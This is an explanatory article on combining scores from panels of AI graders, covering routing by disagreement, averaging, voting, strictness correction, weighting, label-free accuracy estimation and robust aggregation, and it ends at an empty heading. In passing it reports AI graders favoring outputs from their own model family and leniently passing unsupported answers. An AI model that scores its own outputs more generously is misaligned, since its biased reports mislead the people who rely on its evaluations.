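# Resolving disagreement among several AI graders

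## What is being decided when several AI graders disagree?

An AI grader is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Many papers call it an "LLM judge". Developers use AI graders because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and free-form text is hard to check against an answer key. Several graders that score the same items form a panel, and the aggregate is the single score or verdict that an evaluator computes from their scores.

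Graders on a panel often disagree. The evaluator then has to decide whether their scores are good enough to record a score for the item and, if so, what that score should be. If they are not good enough, the evaluator escalates the item, which means sending it to a further stage such as a stronger model or a person. Under one proposed rule, both decisions depend on the size of the disagreement. The evaluator averages the scores when they are close, runs an adversarial check when they are moderately far apart, and asks an expert when they are very far apart. This saves expert time for items on which the graders differ widely. The rule's main weakness is that it misses errors that all the graders share, because those errors cause no disagreement.

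### Graders and panels

A grader receives a prompt that contains the output, instructions for scoring and sometimes a reference answer. It may return a number, a series of pass or fail verdicts, or a choice between two outputs. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score essays written for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on the exam's scale of 0 to 1000. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, one model checks each brief against a rubric and lists the items that the brief fails, with quoted evidence; the basic score is the fraction of items passed. For *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of AI agents that do data science, three graders voted on 500 anonymized pairs that people had also voted on.

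The form of the grades limits how graders can disagree. Numeric scores can differ by a little or a lot, while three pass-or-fail verdicts are either unanimous or split two to one.

In early 2024, the usual grader was a single large model, most often OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) criticized this approach because graders tend to favor outputs from their own model family, GPT-4's verdicts shifted with minor changes to the prompt, and large models cost a lot to run. They instead tried a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model scored independently. For question answering, where the verdict was correct or incorrect, they took the majority verdict. For chatbot comparisons on a five-point scale, they averaged the scores because three graders often produced no clear majority.

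They compared the verdicts with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. On one set of factual questions, the panel reached 0.763 and GPT-4 reached 0.627. Some of this gap was due to prompting, since an instruction not to "overthink" raised GPT-4's kappa on the same questions to 0.725. On another of the three question sets, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel it belonged to (0.873 against 0.867). The panel's ranking of chatbots also correlated better than GPT-4's with the ranking from crowdsourced human votes (0.917 against 0.817), and the panel cost seven to eight times less to run.

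Later work found the same thing on a larger scale. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language inference, the task of judging what follows from a short text. The best single grader matched or beat the panel on every dataset. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that a majority vote of three graders did worse than the strongest of the three, at about five times the cost. Panels are still useful because an evaluator needs human labels to find out which grader is best before relying on it alone. A panel also shows how much its members disagree, which is the information needed for routing.

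Panels of AI graders are still common. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 assess each case independently, and GPT-6 Astra rules on any case where they disagree on any label. Without such a ruling, the result depends on how the evaluator combines the scores, even when all graders have equal weight. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behavior, counts a score of 4 or more as a pass. The pass rate for its easiest group of tasks was 60.1% when all three graders had to pass an output and 79.5% when two were enough.

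### What a score is made of

Two graders can differ for several reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies. A simple model separates them:

score = true quality + strictness offset + shared error + grader-specific error

The score that grader g gives item i is s(i,g) = q(i) + b(g) + c(i) + e(i,g). The strictness offset b depends only on the grader, the shared error c depends only on the item, and the grader-specific error e depends on both.

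Suppose several teachers mark the same pile of history exams. An exam's true quality is the mark a careful examiner would give it with a correct answer key and plenty of time. One teacher marks every exam half a grade lower than the others do, which is a strictness offset. The answer key has a misprinted date, so every teacher makes a shared error by taking marks off pupils who got the date right. One teacher also skips a page of one exam and gives it the wrong mark, which is a grader-specific error.

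Strictness offsets among AI graders can be large. The twelve models in Sunkavalli's study differed in average severity by up to 219 points out of 1000 on the same essays. On a second set of essays, in English, the graders were spread over 15 to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The gap was smaller but still large enough to matter in *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction following, where Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same saved responses an average of 68.1% and GPT-5.5 gave them 61.2%. An offset often leaves the order of models intact. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, three graders from three vendors re-scored five models. One grader was 2.4 points stricter on average than the other two, but all three ranked the models identically. However, an offset causes problems for a rule based on the gap between scores, because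 it produces a gap on every item, including items on which the graders don't really disagree.

Grader-specific error includes randomness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two graders scored the same responses 50 times. Differences between repeated runs on the same question accounted for 44.7% of the total variance in scores. Some of the disagreement on any panel is therefore the kind a single grader would show if it scored the same response repeatedly.

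AI graders can share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language-model graders gave the same wrong answer on at least 82 of 84 items that a cheaper type of grading model had got wrong with high confidence. Shared errors can also lean in one direction. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, 14 models checked feedback on faulty student programs. They accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

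In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) use a related model that splits benchmark scores into several components, including an offset for each grader and a residual. They measure each offset against the panel's own mean, and they note that any bias common to the whole panel becomes part of that mean. The four-part model separates that mean into true quality and shared error, though the two are much harder to separate with data than in an equation. Their results also show a case where a constant offset is too simple. When five models graded one another's answers to a set of conversation questions, Qwen's answers averaged 8.02 out of 10 from Qwen itself and 5.99 from Claude, but the two graders' scores were far closer on the stronger models' answers. The four-part model has to include a grader's extra generosity toward one kind of output in the grader-specific term.

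Some items have no single right score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Where the grading regulations settled the score, everyone agreed. Where the regulations were silent, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while the models overwhelmingly adopted the reading most examiners held. For such an item, q(i) is not one number, and agreement among the models hides a dispute among the experts. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, says that low agreement among human reviewers may mean the rubric is loose and needs rewriting, but it may also mean that experts dispute the question, in which case it is more faithful to report the spread of scores than to revise it away.

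### The three-way routing rule

A routing rule decides whether to accept a panel's aggregate score for an item or pass the item on. It bases this decision on a disagreement statistic, a number that measures how far apart the panel's scores on that item are.

1. Several graders score the item independently.
2. The evaluator computes a disagreement statistic. The simplest is the range, the highest score minus the lowest.
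3. If the statistic is at or below a lower threshold, the evaluator records the average score.
4. If it lies above the lower threshold but not above an upper one, the item goes to an adversarial check, in which a model has instructions to attack the score before anyone accepts it.
5. If it lies above the upper threshold, a qualified person rules on the item.

The rule does not specify the thresholds or what happens when the adversarial check is inconclusive, although sending the item to the expert would be the natural next step.

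No published study appears to have tested this whole rule, with fixed thresholds, against human labels. The closest in design is *Graduated Dissent* (2026), a proposal without empirical results for resolving disagreement between models' answers rather than their grades. It accepts an answer when the models closely agree, accepts the majority answer with a warning when they disagree moderately, and otherwise starts an adversarial cross-examination that can end with an outside check or human judgment. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, describes working software that starts a second round of scoring or a debate when the range of scores exceeds a set threshold, and otherwise uses the median. People can then review the contested scores. Bousetouane leaves the threshold configurable, and the experiments compare large and small grading models with each other, not with human scores.

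*Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an end-to-end test of a somewhat different procedure. Two copies of one model debate whether a passage is relevant to a query, one starting from "relevant" and the other from "irrelevant". If they agree within two rounds, their label stands; if not, people decide. On 700 test items with expert labels, the automatic labels reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on relevant and on irrelevant passages) of 95.2%, and only 3.5% of items went to people. This is encouraging for adversarial checks followed by human review, but every item went through the debate, so the study had no averaging stage and no threshold on the spread of scores.

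Researchers have tested the parts of the three-way rule separately, with mixed results. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) examined routing, using the variance of a small model's repeated scores to decide when to bring in a larger model. Variance correlated only weakly with correctness (-0.13), and the paper recommends none of the three versions it tried. A panel of different models might give a better signal than one model's repeated scores. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with majority vote. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash on one dataset from 77.75% to 81.83%, but lowered that of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on another from 81.80% to 74.00%. The idea of three bands has become textbook advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a unanimous verdict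 from three graders as high confidence, a two-to-one split as medium and a three-way tie as low.

### Three items

In this example, a panel of three graders has scored three items from 1 to 10. The lower threshold is a range of 1 and the upper threshold is a range of 4, both chosen for illustration.

| Scores | True quality | Range | Average | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 1 | 7.3 | Records the average |
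| 3, 8, 9 | Unknown | 6 | 6.7 | Asks an expert |
| 8, 8, 8 | 4 | 0 | 8.0 | Records the average |

When the graders give scores of 7, 7 and 8, the rule works as intended. The recorded score is a third of a point too high, which is too small an error to justify an expert's time.

The scores 3, 8, 9 are harder to interpret. No grader came within a point of their average, 6.7. The first grader may have misread the output or caught a flaw the others missed, or the item may be open to two readings. The low score may also be partly due to that grader's usual strictness. If the first grader usually scores 2 points below the others, correcting for this gives 5, 8, 9, the range drops from 6 to 4, and the item goes to an adversarial check instead of an expert. The route therefore depends on both the thresholds and whether the evaluator has already corrected for strictness offsets.

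The scores 8, 8, 8 agree, so the item gets no adversarial check or expert review, and the recorded score is 4 points too high. In the four-part model, this item has a shared error of +4 and no other error. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the range or variance, so an evaluator who has only these scores cannot tell this item from one that deserves an 8. In one dataset, Kohli's nine graders were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they were wrong, judged by the majority of 100 human annotators. *JuryProbe* (2026), a study of panels that check factual claims, examines when agreement should stop counting as evidence.

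## How should the graders' scores be combined?

The three-way rule records the average when the graders' scores are close. An average is the most common aggregate, but evaluators also use medians, votes and weighted combinations. Each works under different assumptions about how graders err. The simplest need only the scores, while others also need an estimate of each grader's accuracy, which usually requires people to label some items first.

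### Mean, median and majority vote

The mean gives every grader the same weight and reduces grader-specific error. If these errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the mean of N scores has an error variance of σ²/N, so using three graders cuts the variance to a third. The reduction is smaller if the errors are positively correlated. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the graders share.

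One very wrong score can move the mean a long way. For scores of 3, 8 and 9, the mean is 6.7 and the median (the middle score) is 8. The median is better if the first grader misread the output, but worse if that grader alone noticed a serious flaw. An evaluator who uses the median assumes that most graders are roughly right on most items. The median is also somewhat less accurate than the mean when no grader fails. With three graders whose errors are normally distributed, its error variance is about 35% larger.

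For pass-or-fail verdicts, a majority vote is the counterpart of the median. If three independent graders are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when the graders are usually wrong. If each of the three is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

An evaluator can also require more than a majority, which can change the results substantially. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for promises in companies' privacy policies that contradict practices described elsewhere in the same policy. Three graders judged 293 candidate pairs, each a promise and a practice, from a set of 123 companies. At least two graders confirmed a contradiction in 32 pairs, and all three did in 12. Requiring unanimity would have reduced the number of companies with a confirmed contradiction from 15 to 8. Accepting a single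 vote would have raised the number of confirmed pairs to roughly 60.

Changing the voting threshold made more difference than changing the graders. Brackin's original study found contradictions at 12.2% of companies, but the figure would have been 6.5% if the graders had to be unanimous. Seven months later, Brackin repeated the study with new models at every stage, including three graders from different companies, and found contradictions at 13.0% of companies. No privacy lawyer has checked the verdicts, so nobody knows which threshold is most accurate. Brackin reviewed the confirmed pairs and found no clear errors, but already knew how the panel had voted. Because the review covered only those pairs, it couldn't show how many contradictions the panel had missed.

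### Removing strictness offsets

To remove strictness offsets, the evaluator calculates each grader's average score over a set of items that the whole panel has scored. The grader's offset is that average minus the panel's average, and the evaluator subtracts it from all of that grader's scores. This step needs no human labels.

If the grader that gave the 3 usually scores 2 points below the other two, the offsets are -1.3, +0.7 and +0.7, and the corrected scores are 4.3, 7.3 and 8.3. The median falls from 8 to 7.3, but the mean stays at 6.7 because the offsets of a full panel add up to zero. The correction therefore matters for medians, weighted averages and routing, but not for the plain average of a full panel. It also matters when graders have scored different items, since an item scored by strict graders would otherwise look worse than it is.

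The correction assumes that a grader is equally strict about everything, but *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) found an exception. It compared the scores that 23 models gave to 631 opening debate speeches, on a scale of 1 to 5, with the ratings of 15 people per speech. One of the strongest graders, Qwen 72B, gave speeches by expert human debaters an average of about 4, as the human raters did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a much older language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. A single correction that fixed the GPT-2 scores would make the scores for the human debaters far too high. Other strong graders followed a similar pattern, so comparing them only with one another would have hidden much of the problem.

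### Giving better graders more weight

If human labels show that some graders are more accurate than others, the evaluator can give the more accurate ones more weight. For numeric scores, the standard weights are proportional to the inverse of each grader's error variance. Suppose grader 1 has an error variance of 1 and grader 2 has one of 4. The inverses are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the errors are independent, the weighted average has an error variance of 0.8, while a plain average has one of 1.25, which is worse than using grader 1 alone.

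If the graders tend to err together, these weights are no longer the best ones. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the error variance rises to 1.31. The best weights then depend on the covariance matrix Σ, which holds each grader's error variance and the covariance of each pair. They are proportional to Σ⁻¹1, where 1 is a column of ones, and they change quickly with the correlation:

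| Correlation between errors | Weight of grader 1 | Weight of grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | -0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | -0.57 |

A negative weight can make the aggregate lower than either grader's score. If grader 1 gives an output 6 and grader 2 gives it 9, the aggregate at a correlation of 0.8 is 1.33 × 6 - 0.33 × 9 = 5. This is because the two graders usually err in the same direction and grader 2 errs further, so a 9 next to a 6 suggests that both scores are too high.

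However, the evaluator has to estimate the correlation, and a modest mistake can make the weights harmful. The weights 1.33 and -0.33 give an error variance of 0.8 if the correlation is 0.8. If it is 0.5, they give 1.33, compared with 1 for grader 1 alone. A panel of nine graders has 36 such correlations, all of which must be estimated from a limited number of labeled items. Some statistical models represent dependence between graders with fewer parameters, but they still have to estimate it.

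For votes, the corresponding weight is the log-odds of a grader's accuracy, log(p / (1 - p)), where p is the share of items it gets right. The side with the larger total weight wins. Graders with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 get weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker graders have a combined weight of 1.69, so the best grader outvotes them. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a simple majority of the same graders. If a third 0.7-accuracy grader were added, the three weaker graders would have a combined weight of 2.54 and could outvote the best one.

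In the three-grader example, the weighted vote always matches the best grader's verdict, so the other two graders don't make it more accurate. But they help the evaluator judge how much to trust each verdict. If passes and fails are equally common and the graders err independently, the best grader's verdict is right 98% of the time when both of the others agree with it, 90% when one does and 62% when neither does.

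Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested whether this is a good enough reason to keep weak graders. The study used four benchmarks of paired responses in which one response is known to be better. The panels had 38 to 174 members, many of them reward models, which are trained to score responses. Li set the weights using the known labels of half the items (the calibration set) and tested the result on the other half. Li also adjusted the panel's stated confidence to match how often it was right, then compared the full panel with its five most accurate members.

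The full panel gave better probabilities than the top five graders on all four benchmarks. Log loss, the measure used, is 0 for a perfect forecast and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers, the loss was 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the top five. On RewardBench 2, it was 0.006 and 0.013. Both of these losses are tiny, equivalent to giving the right answer a typical probability of 99.4% and 98.7%. Without the final adjustment, removing weak graders could improve accuracy. Weak graders are therefore worth keeping when the evaluator wants to know how confident to be and has enough labels to calibrate them, but they can still make a plain majority vote worse.

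Li's analysis also covers graders that are usually wrong. A grader with an accuracy of 0.3 gets a weight of -0.85, so its vote counts for the other side. It is as informative as a grader with an accuracy of 0.7, provided the evaluator knows it is usually wrong. Only a grader with an accuracy of exactly 0.5 is useless. Because a small calibration set can make a grader look better than it is, Li adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each grader's record. A grader that is right on 9 of 10 items then gets a weight of 1.61, and one that is right on 90 of 100 gets 2.11.

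### Estimating accuracy without human labels

An evaluator without labels can still learn something about the graders' accuracy from how they agree with one another. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method for this, which they developed for human observers.

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate a confusion matrix for each grader. This is a table that gives, for each true label, how often the grader returns each possible verdict.
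3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing. From the second round on, an item that is 70% likely to be a pass counts as 0.7 of a pass and 0.3 of a fail.

In step 3, the probability that an item has label c is proportional to μ(c) × π₁(c, v₁) × π₂(c, v₂) × …. Here μ(c) is the share of all items with label c, and π₁(c, v₁) is how often grader 1 returns verdict v₁ when the true label is c.

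Suppose that graders A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, which the evaluator doesn't know. They vote on 100 items, half of them passes, and each grader is equally accurate on passes and fails, so that one number sums up its confusion matrix. If their errors are independent, the expected result is that all three agree on 45 items. B is alone against the others on 21 items, C on 21 and A on 13. The estimates then develop like this:

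| Round | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C | Probability that A is right when B and C outvote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Final | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The first round overrates B and C because it treats every majority verdict as correct. By the end, the method has recovered the true accuracies and switched to A's verdict on the 13 items where B and C outvoted A. This works because A agrees with each of the other two on 66 items, while B and C agree with each other on only 58. If graders err independently, the ones that agree most with the rest are the most accurate.

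Multiplying the terms in step 3 is valid only if the graders' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If C were an exact copy of B, the two would agree on all 100 items, and the method would estimate that both are perfect and that A, the best grader, is right only 66% of the time. Real AI graders are not exact copies of one another, but they are far from independent. The nine graders in Kohli's study were equivalent to about two independent votes.

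*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model but keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing the most likely one. An item that is 70% likely to be correct, 20% likely to be partly correct and 10% likely to be wrong gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8 points. The aim is a ranking of AI systems that doesn't change much when a few annotators drop out.

In simulations where 40% of the annotators were adversarial, the mean squared error of the systems' scores was 0.0035 for Dawid-Skene, 0.0055 for STABLEVAL and 0.0084 for majority vote. With only three labels per item, the size of many AI panels, Dawid-Skene again had the smallest error (0.0036). STABLEVAL had a larger error than majority vote (0.0057 against 0.0048), although Bonagiri and colleagues describe STABLEVAL as consistently better.

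The tests also used four sets of real human labels. On one, with 65 annotators who often disagreed, STABLEVAL gave the most stable ranking and changed one system's score by 0.144 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the order of the six systems stayed the same. On two others, all three methods were perfectly stable. On the smallest, with two annotators and 39 responses, STABLEVAL was the least stable. All these labels came from people or simulations, so the tests don't show how well the method works when AI graders share errors.

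### Combining pairwise comparisons

Many graders compare two outputs instead of scoring each one. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn these comparisons into a ranking. It gives every output i a strength s(i), and the probability that output i beats output j is 1 / (1 + e^-(s(i) - s(j))). An output that is 2 points stronger than another should beat it 88% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons.

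This standard model treats all graders as equally reliable. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) add a number σ(k) for each grader and divide the difference in strength by it. A 2-point difference then means an 88% preference for a grader with σ = 1, but only 62% for one with σ = 4. Their model, BT-sigma, estimates the strengths and the σ values together, without human labels.

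The model can identify unreliable graders because they tend to contradict themselves. If a grader prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no ranking can fit all three preferences. The model gives such a grader a large σ, so that grader's comparisons have less influence on the result. Graders also tend to favor the output in a particular position in the prompt, either first or second. Qian and colleagues therefore have each grader compare every pair in both orders and average the two answers before fitting the model.

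The tests of BT-sigma used eight small open-weight graders with about 3 to 9 billion parameters each. The main test, SummEval, has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each. People scored the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives the rank correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Average of the graders' preference probabilities | 45.15 |
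| Bradley-Terry with wins and losses only | 47.34 |
| Bradley-Terry with probabilities | 49.40 |
| BT-sigma | 50.50 |

Most of the improvement over averaging comes from fitting a single ranking, and allowing for differences in the graders' reliability adds 1.1 points. The best grader on the panel, Gemma 2 9B, reached 50.40 alone with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. BT-sigma did about as well without needing labels to identify that grader, which is useful to an evaluator who has none. On a second dataset, of conversational replies, BT-sigma beat the ordinary model on three of four qualities and did slightly worse on coherence.

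The estimated reliabilities were also sensible. Graders with a small σ tended to agree more with people (a correlation of 0.72 on SummEval) and contradict themselves less (0.90). But a grader can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer response. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the panel shares such a bias, the final ranking may have it too. Their method also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, which many commercial models don't provide.

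### Protecting the aggregate from broken scores

Some scores are meaningless because the grader refused to answer or returned text from which the software could not extract a score. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, measured how often extraction failed for 13 open-weight graders. The average failure rate was 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model failed on 33% of items. Their software records each such failure as a row of zeros, which is then averaged with the other scores.

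RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median. When graders score several qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and correctness, each grader's scores form a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the graders' points. The calculation starts from the mean, then repeatedly takes a weighted average of the graders' points until the estimate settles. Each point's weight is one divided by its distance from the current estimate. When each grader gives only one score, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

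Taking the median of each quality separately would be simpler, but it can miss an unusual combination of scores. Suppose two qualities both deserve 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a broken grader returns 0 for one and 5 for the other. Each score could be genuine on its own, but together they put the grader far from the rest of the panel, so the geometric median gives that grader less weight.

Acharya and colleagues tested RoPoLL by replacing a share of real scores with corrupted ones. In one test on human-rated responses, they set 30% of the scores to random combinations of the lowest and highest possible values. On a scale from 0 to 4, a panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 points with RoPoLL and about 1.45 with the mean. Mistral Large 3, which is almost 18 times as large as the three models combined, had an error of 1.55 on its own under the same corruption. When the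 corrupted scores were all zeros or the reverse of the true scores, RoPoLL and the mean performed about equally well. With no corruption, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and the median increase was 0.9%.

They also make a stronger claim, that a single corrupted grader can bias the mean without limit, however large the panel is. This isn't true on a bounded scale. The bias of the mean is

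(1/N) × the sum over graders of α(g) × (m(g) - q),

where α(g) is how often grader g fails, m(g) is its average score when it does, and q is the true quality. To make the bias as large as they like, Acharya and colleagues move m(g) further away as the panel grows. If the scale has width K, however, m(g) can never be more than K from q, so one corrupted grader can shift the mean by at most K/N. On a scale from 1 to 10, that is 3 points for a panel of three and 1 point for a panel of nine. A larger panel does dilute one bad grader. It doesn't help if every grader fails equally often, but even then the bias cannot exceed the failure rate times K.

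The claim of unlimited bias depends on scores outside the scale. Acharya and colleagues restrict the true scores to a fixed range but let corrupted scores fall anywhere, and their most dramatic result relies on this. With extreme corrupted scores, the mean's error reached about 4,951 on a 0-to-4 scale, while RoPoLL's was about 9.2. Checking that each score was within the scale would have rejected nearly all of those corrupted scores.

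Such checks are worth having because impossible scores get into real data. Sternlicht and colleagues, for example, recorded -1 on their scale from 1 to 5 whenever they couldn't extract a score. Li instead treated unreadable verdicts as missing and left them out of the vote, which removes this kind of corruption without a new aggregation method. RoPoLL is still useful for scores that are badly wrong but within the scale. With three graders, it can withstand one bad score but not two that are wrong in the same way, so it doesn't protect against an error that all the graders share.

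### When combining helps

Sternlicht and colleagues also tried combining graders on the debate speeches. Combining three fairly weak graders (GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) improved agreement with the average human rating by about 5 points. Combining a larger panel of strong graders did not improve agreement. A likely explanation is that the weak graders made many separate mistakes, which averaging reduced, while the strong graders mostly differed from people in the same ways.

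Their study ranked speeches by overall quality, but results are similar for checks of factual support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a system that checks whether answers based on retrieved documents contain unsupported claims. A majority vote of three graders often did better than a single grader, but on one set of questions OpenAI's o3-mini-high alone did better than the vote. The leaderboard uses only one grader to save money, which is reasonable if a comparison with human labels has already shown that the grader is strong.

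### What public leaderboards do

Another reason to use several graders on a leaderboard is that a grader's preference for its own outputs is a problem if its developer also has a model there. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether long answers stick to a document supplied with the question, it dealt with this by averaging scores from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

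In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three graders each decide whether the document supports every claim in an answer. Each grader's score for a model is the percentage of answers that pass, and the final score is the average of the three percentages. An answer that only two graders pass therefore earns two-thirds of a point, whereas a majority vote would give it a full point. The graders also check whether the answer responds to the request, because a vague answer could otherwise score well by making hardly any claims.

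Jacovi and colleagues found that the models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. If only one of three graders favors a model, averaging the three scores reduces that advantage to about 1.1%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one grader on the panel, so their models should benefit by similar amounts. Comparisons among the three are therefore fairly safe, but models from a company without a grader are at a slight disadvantage.

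Averaging doesn't correct a fault that all the graders share. Jacovi and colleagues tested the graders on 402 answers with human labels and chose the best of seven prompts for each grader. Even so, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the answers that people had marked as unsupported, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 56%. These rates average about 44%, so averaging the graders' scores still gives unsupported answers far too much credit.

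An earlier test also suggests that a panel can reverse a bias without making the ranking more accurate. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) compares rankings on the Arena-Hard benchmark with a ranking based on human votes. GPT-4 Turbo alone placed OpenAI's models an average of 0.6 places too high and Anthropic's 0.8 places too low. A panel placed OpenAI's models 0.4 places too low and Anthropic's 0.4 places too high. The panel's averages were closer to zero, but its errors across all nine models added up to 8 places, compared with 7 for GPT-4 Turbo.

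*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of FACTS Grounding, released in December 2025, with newer and more accurate graders. FACTS Grounding is now one of four benchmarks, covering supplied documents, images, factual recall and web search, whose scores are averaged to give the overall score. For questions about images, a single automated grader, rather than a panel, checks each answer against a list of facts written by people. Its estimates of how many essential facts an answer covered had a correlation of 0.64 with human judgments.

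Some smaller leaderboards never let a grader score models from its own company. This removes direct self-preference, but different models then face different graders. A model that the strictest grader doesn't score gains an advantage, so the evaluator has to adjust for each grader's strictness before comparing the scores.

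## Which measure of disagreement should be used, and what does it show?

A routing rule can use any of several disagreement statistics, including the range. With three graders, the choice matters less than it seems, because these statistics are all imprecise and all reflect differences between graders that have nothing to do with the item.

### Statistics for a single item

The table applies five statistics to the scores 3, 8, 9, with 7, 8, 9 for comparison.

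| Statistic | How to calculate it | 3, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Highest score minus lowest | 6 | 2 |
| Variance | Sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by the number of scores minus one | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the variance | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Distance of the lone dissenter | Gap between the most isolated score and the mean of the others | 5.5 | 1.5 |
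| Entropy of the votes, if 6 is a pass | -Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of votes for each verdict | 0.92 bits | 0 bits |

Entropy suits verdicts rather than scores because it ignores how far apart the scores are. If each score counts as its own category, the sets (3, 8, 9) and (7, 8, 9) both have an entropy of 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three graders. With pass-or-fail votes from three graders, entropy can only be 0 or 0.92 bits, which is too few values for a rule with three bands.

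For three numeric scores, the standard deviation always lies between 0.50 and 0.58 times the range, so an evaluator may as well use the range, which is easier to explain. The range is less suitable for larger panels because it tends to widen as graders are added. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected range is 2.5 for three graders and 4.5 for nine. A threshold of 4 would send most of the larger panel's items to an expert, although its members disagree no more than those of the smaller panel.

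The lone dissenter's distance from the other graders distinguishes a single outlier from general scatter. The scores 3, 8, 9 and 3, 6, 9 have the same range, but the 3 is 5.5 points from the average of the other two scores in the first set and 4.5 in the second. This measure helps find a dissenter, but it doesn't show whether the dissenter is wrong.

An evaluator may also want some graders' dissent to count for more. Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, designed a statistic for this. Their system checks each step of a model's reasoning about an image. Three graders, which are the same small model with different instructions, score the step from 0 to 1 for its accuracy about the image, its logic and its relevance. A formula then pulls the scores together:

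adjusted score = (m + λ × original score) / (1 + λ)

Here m is the mean of the other two adjusted scores, and λ sets how strongly a grader resists the pull. λ is 1.5 for the visual grader, 1.0 for the logical grader and 0.8 for the relevance grader. The dispersion is the average distance of the adjusted scores from their mean. The system accepts a step if that mean is above 0.6 and the dispersion is below 0.1.

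Sinha and colleagues compare two steps, one scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the other 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. Both have a mean score of 0.67, so an average alone would treat them the same. The first has a dispersion of 0.13, so the system rejects it. For the second, Sinha and colleagues report a dispersion of 0.04, although their formula gives 0.02. The system accepts the step at either value. Ordinary variance would also separate the two steps, so the example doesn't show that the new formula is needed.

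Unlike variance, the formula's result depends on which grader disagrees. If the visual grader gives 0.35 and the others give 0.9, the dispersion is 0.11 and the system rejects the step. If the relevance grader gives the 0.35 instead, the variance is the same, but the dispersion is 0.09 and the step passes.

### Agreement across a whole panel

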